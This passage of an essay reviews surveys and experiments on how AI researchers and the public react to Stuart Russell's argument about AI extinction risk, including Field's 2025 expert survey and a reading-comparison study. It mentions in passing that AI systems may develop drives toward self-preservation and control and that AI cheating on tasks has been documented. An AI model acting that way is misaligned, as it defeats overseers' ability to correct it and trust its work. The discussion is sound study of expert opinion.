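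Many respondents also thought the problem important but not worth working on yet. In 2016, 63 percent called work on it less valuable than work on other AI problems, and only 8 percent called it more valuable. By 2022 these figures were 40 and 27 percent. In 2023 respondents still did not generally consider such work more valuable. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on the results, calls it "crazy" not to rank the problem among the field's most important. A reader replied with the mathematician Richard Hamming's maxim that a problem's importance depends on having a reasonable way to attack it, not on its consequences. By that standard, time travel is unimportant. A researcher could therefore find Russell's reasoning sound and still work on something else. Assistance games are meant to provide a way to attack the problem, but few researchers have taken them up.

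### Who answered

Most of the people AI Impacts contacted for its survey did not reply. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace 2024), one reader objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

AI Impacts has a fairly good reply. Its invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and 95 percent of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey, which suggests that few quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Researchers who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5 percent for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, and they probably did not take the survey to promote a cause. However, AI Impacts does not report a similar comparison for Russell's question.

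### Does knowing more make people worry more?

If skeptics doubt the risk only because they haven't encountered the arguments, a clear statement like Russell's should persuade many of them. Field (2025) examined this explanation in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers. They were about 10 percent of the 1,090 he contacted. Of the 111, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Russell's claim about self-protection, or knew only the name. Experts who knew the term better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks.

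Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But the correlation between familiarity with the term and that opinion was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. About 9 percent of the sample worked on AI safety, mostly recruits from a fellowship in the subject, and this group knew the vocabulary and was much more worried than the others. Not knowing the term also doesn't mean rejecting the idea. Most of the experts didn't know it, but 51 percent agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

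Field's figures also show that someone can be both cautious and skeptical. He found that 77 percent of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120 percent, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements, as Pinker would.

### Comparing Russell with other writers

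Field also ran a small experiment that comes closer to a test of Russell's framing. He randomly assigned each expert one of four short readings:

- Russell's 2014 essay
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an older warning about several technologies
- an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario of the near future
- a *Wired* article on the misuse of AI that did not mention existential risk

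The experts rated how convincing the reading was, and gave their opinions on AI risk before and after it.

Russell's essay got the best ratings, but none of the readings changed opinions significantly. Only 87 people, about 22 per text, reached the questions after the reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat approval as persuasion. Readers may like an essay because it contains little they didn't already believe.

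Russell did less well against technical writers. In the pilot study *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, Gates and Burns (2022) had about 28 machine learning researchers go through the same eight introductions to AI safety in a set order. Russell's essay came fifth overall. The researchers agreed with it about as much as with most of the higher-ranked pieces, but found it less informative than the top three. They most liked a series of posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and least liked Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI. Common complaints were that the material was too philosophical or speculative, dwelt on fears and lacked empirical evidence.

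Russell's essay is open to some of these complaints. It has a mathematical observation and several old stories but no experiments, though in 2014 he had few to cite. The cheating by AI systems that METR and others have since documented would probably impress such readers more than the story of King Midas.

Both studies tested experts. Researchers running a similar experiment on the public would have to measure belief carefully. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question gave examples of the odds of other unlikely events. An effect that size could hide any difference between how people respond to Russell's machine and to a killer robot.

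People who choose to attend an event on existential risk are mostly not the skeptics whom Russell wants to reach. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard in which the audience's average estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5 percent before the event, compared with 16.2 percent among AI researchers in 2023.

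### A risk that sounds normal

In his Slate Star Codex review, Scott Alexander wrote that *Human Compatible* makes the risk from superintelligence "not sound weird", and that he could imagine his mother nodding along without surprise. Russell starts with familiar problems such as biased algorithms and social media, and explains them as machines doing what people told them to do, before extending the point to superhuman machines. Much of the book concerns Robbie, a household robot that books appointments and shops for food. The review is evidence of the book's tone more than of its effect, since Alexander was already worried about AI and only imagined his mother's reaction.

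A combative approach may work worse. After Torres attacked Pinker in *Salon*, a commenter wrote in Swedish under Haggstrom's approving post that the article seemed to have failed. Judging by the first part of the magazine's comment thread, the commenter said, readers had mostly dismissed Torres as a nitpicking troublemaker and become more fixed in views like Pinker's. The commenter warned that such arguments can easily "backfire". One person's impression of part of a comment thread is weak evidence, but it fits the complaints from readers in the study by Gates and Burns, who also disliked an emphasis on fear.

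Alexander also noticed a drawback to Russell's calmer approach. In the book, Russell argues for a much weaker claim than Bostrom's, roughly that machines may someday become smarter than people and that this could be a problem. This claim doesn't depend on a sudden leap in ability or swarms of tiny robots, so it is harder to reject, but a reader can accept all of it and conclude only that engineers should be careful.

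People who want researchers to work on extinction risk have made the same complaint about other gentle introductions. One commenter on *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* suggested that Steinhardt's posts may have done well because they make no explicit claim about existential risk and so argue for nothing controversial. The commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read them and continue their career unchanged. Another reader feared that milder pieces might persuade people to work on safety, but on topics that matter less for human survival.

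Relying on present-day harms could also damage Russell's credibility. Alexander thought people had exaggerated several of the book's examples, including faked videos and algorithms that radicalize their users. He asked whether those who joined in every panic about AI would "cry wolf one too many times" and lose their credibility when it mattered most. Later experiments on social media feeds had mixed results, which gives his worry some support, since a skeptic who learns of them may also trust Russell less about superintelligence.

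By late 2026 some prominent researchers had stopped softening their warnings. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The AI Impacts summary had left out this claim.

Opinion in the field seems to have moved as well. In the 2023 survey, 35 percent of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 percent preferred faster progress. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys used different questions, so the size of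 the change is uncertain. Russell's argument had been in print since 2014, so a shift this recent is more likely to have been caused by what AI systems had begun to do than by his argument.
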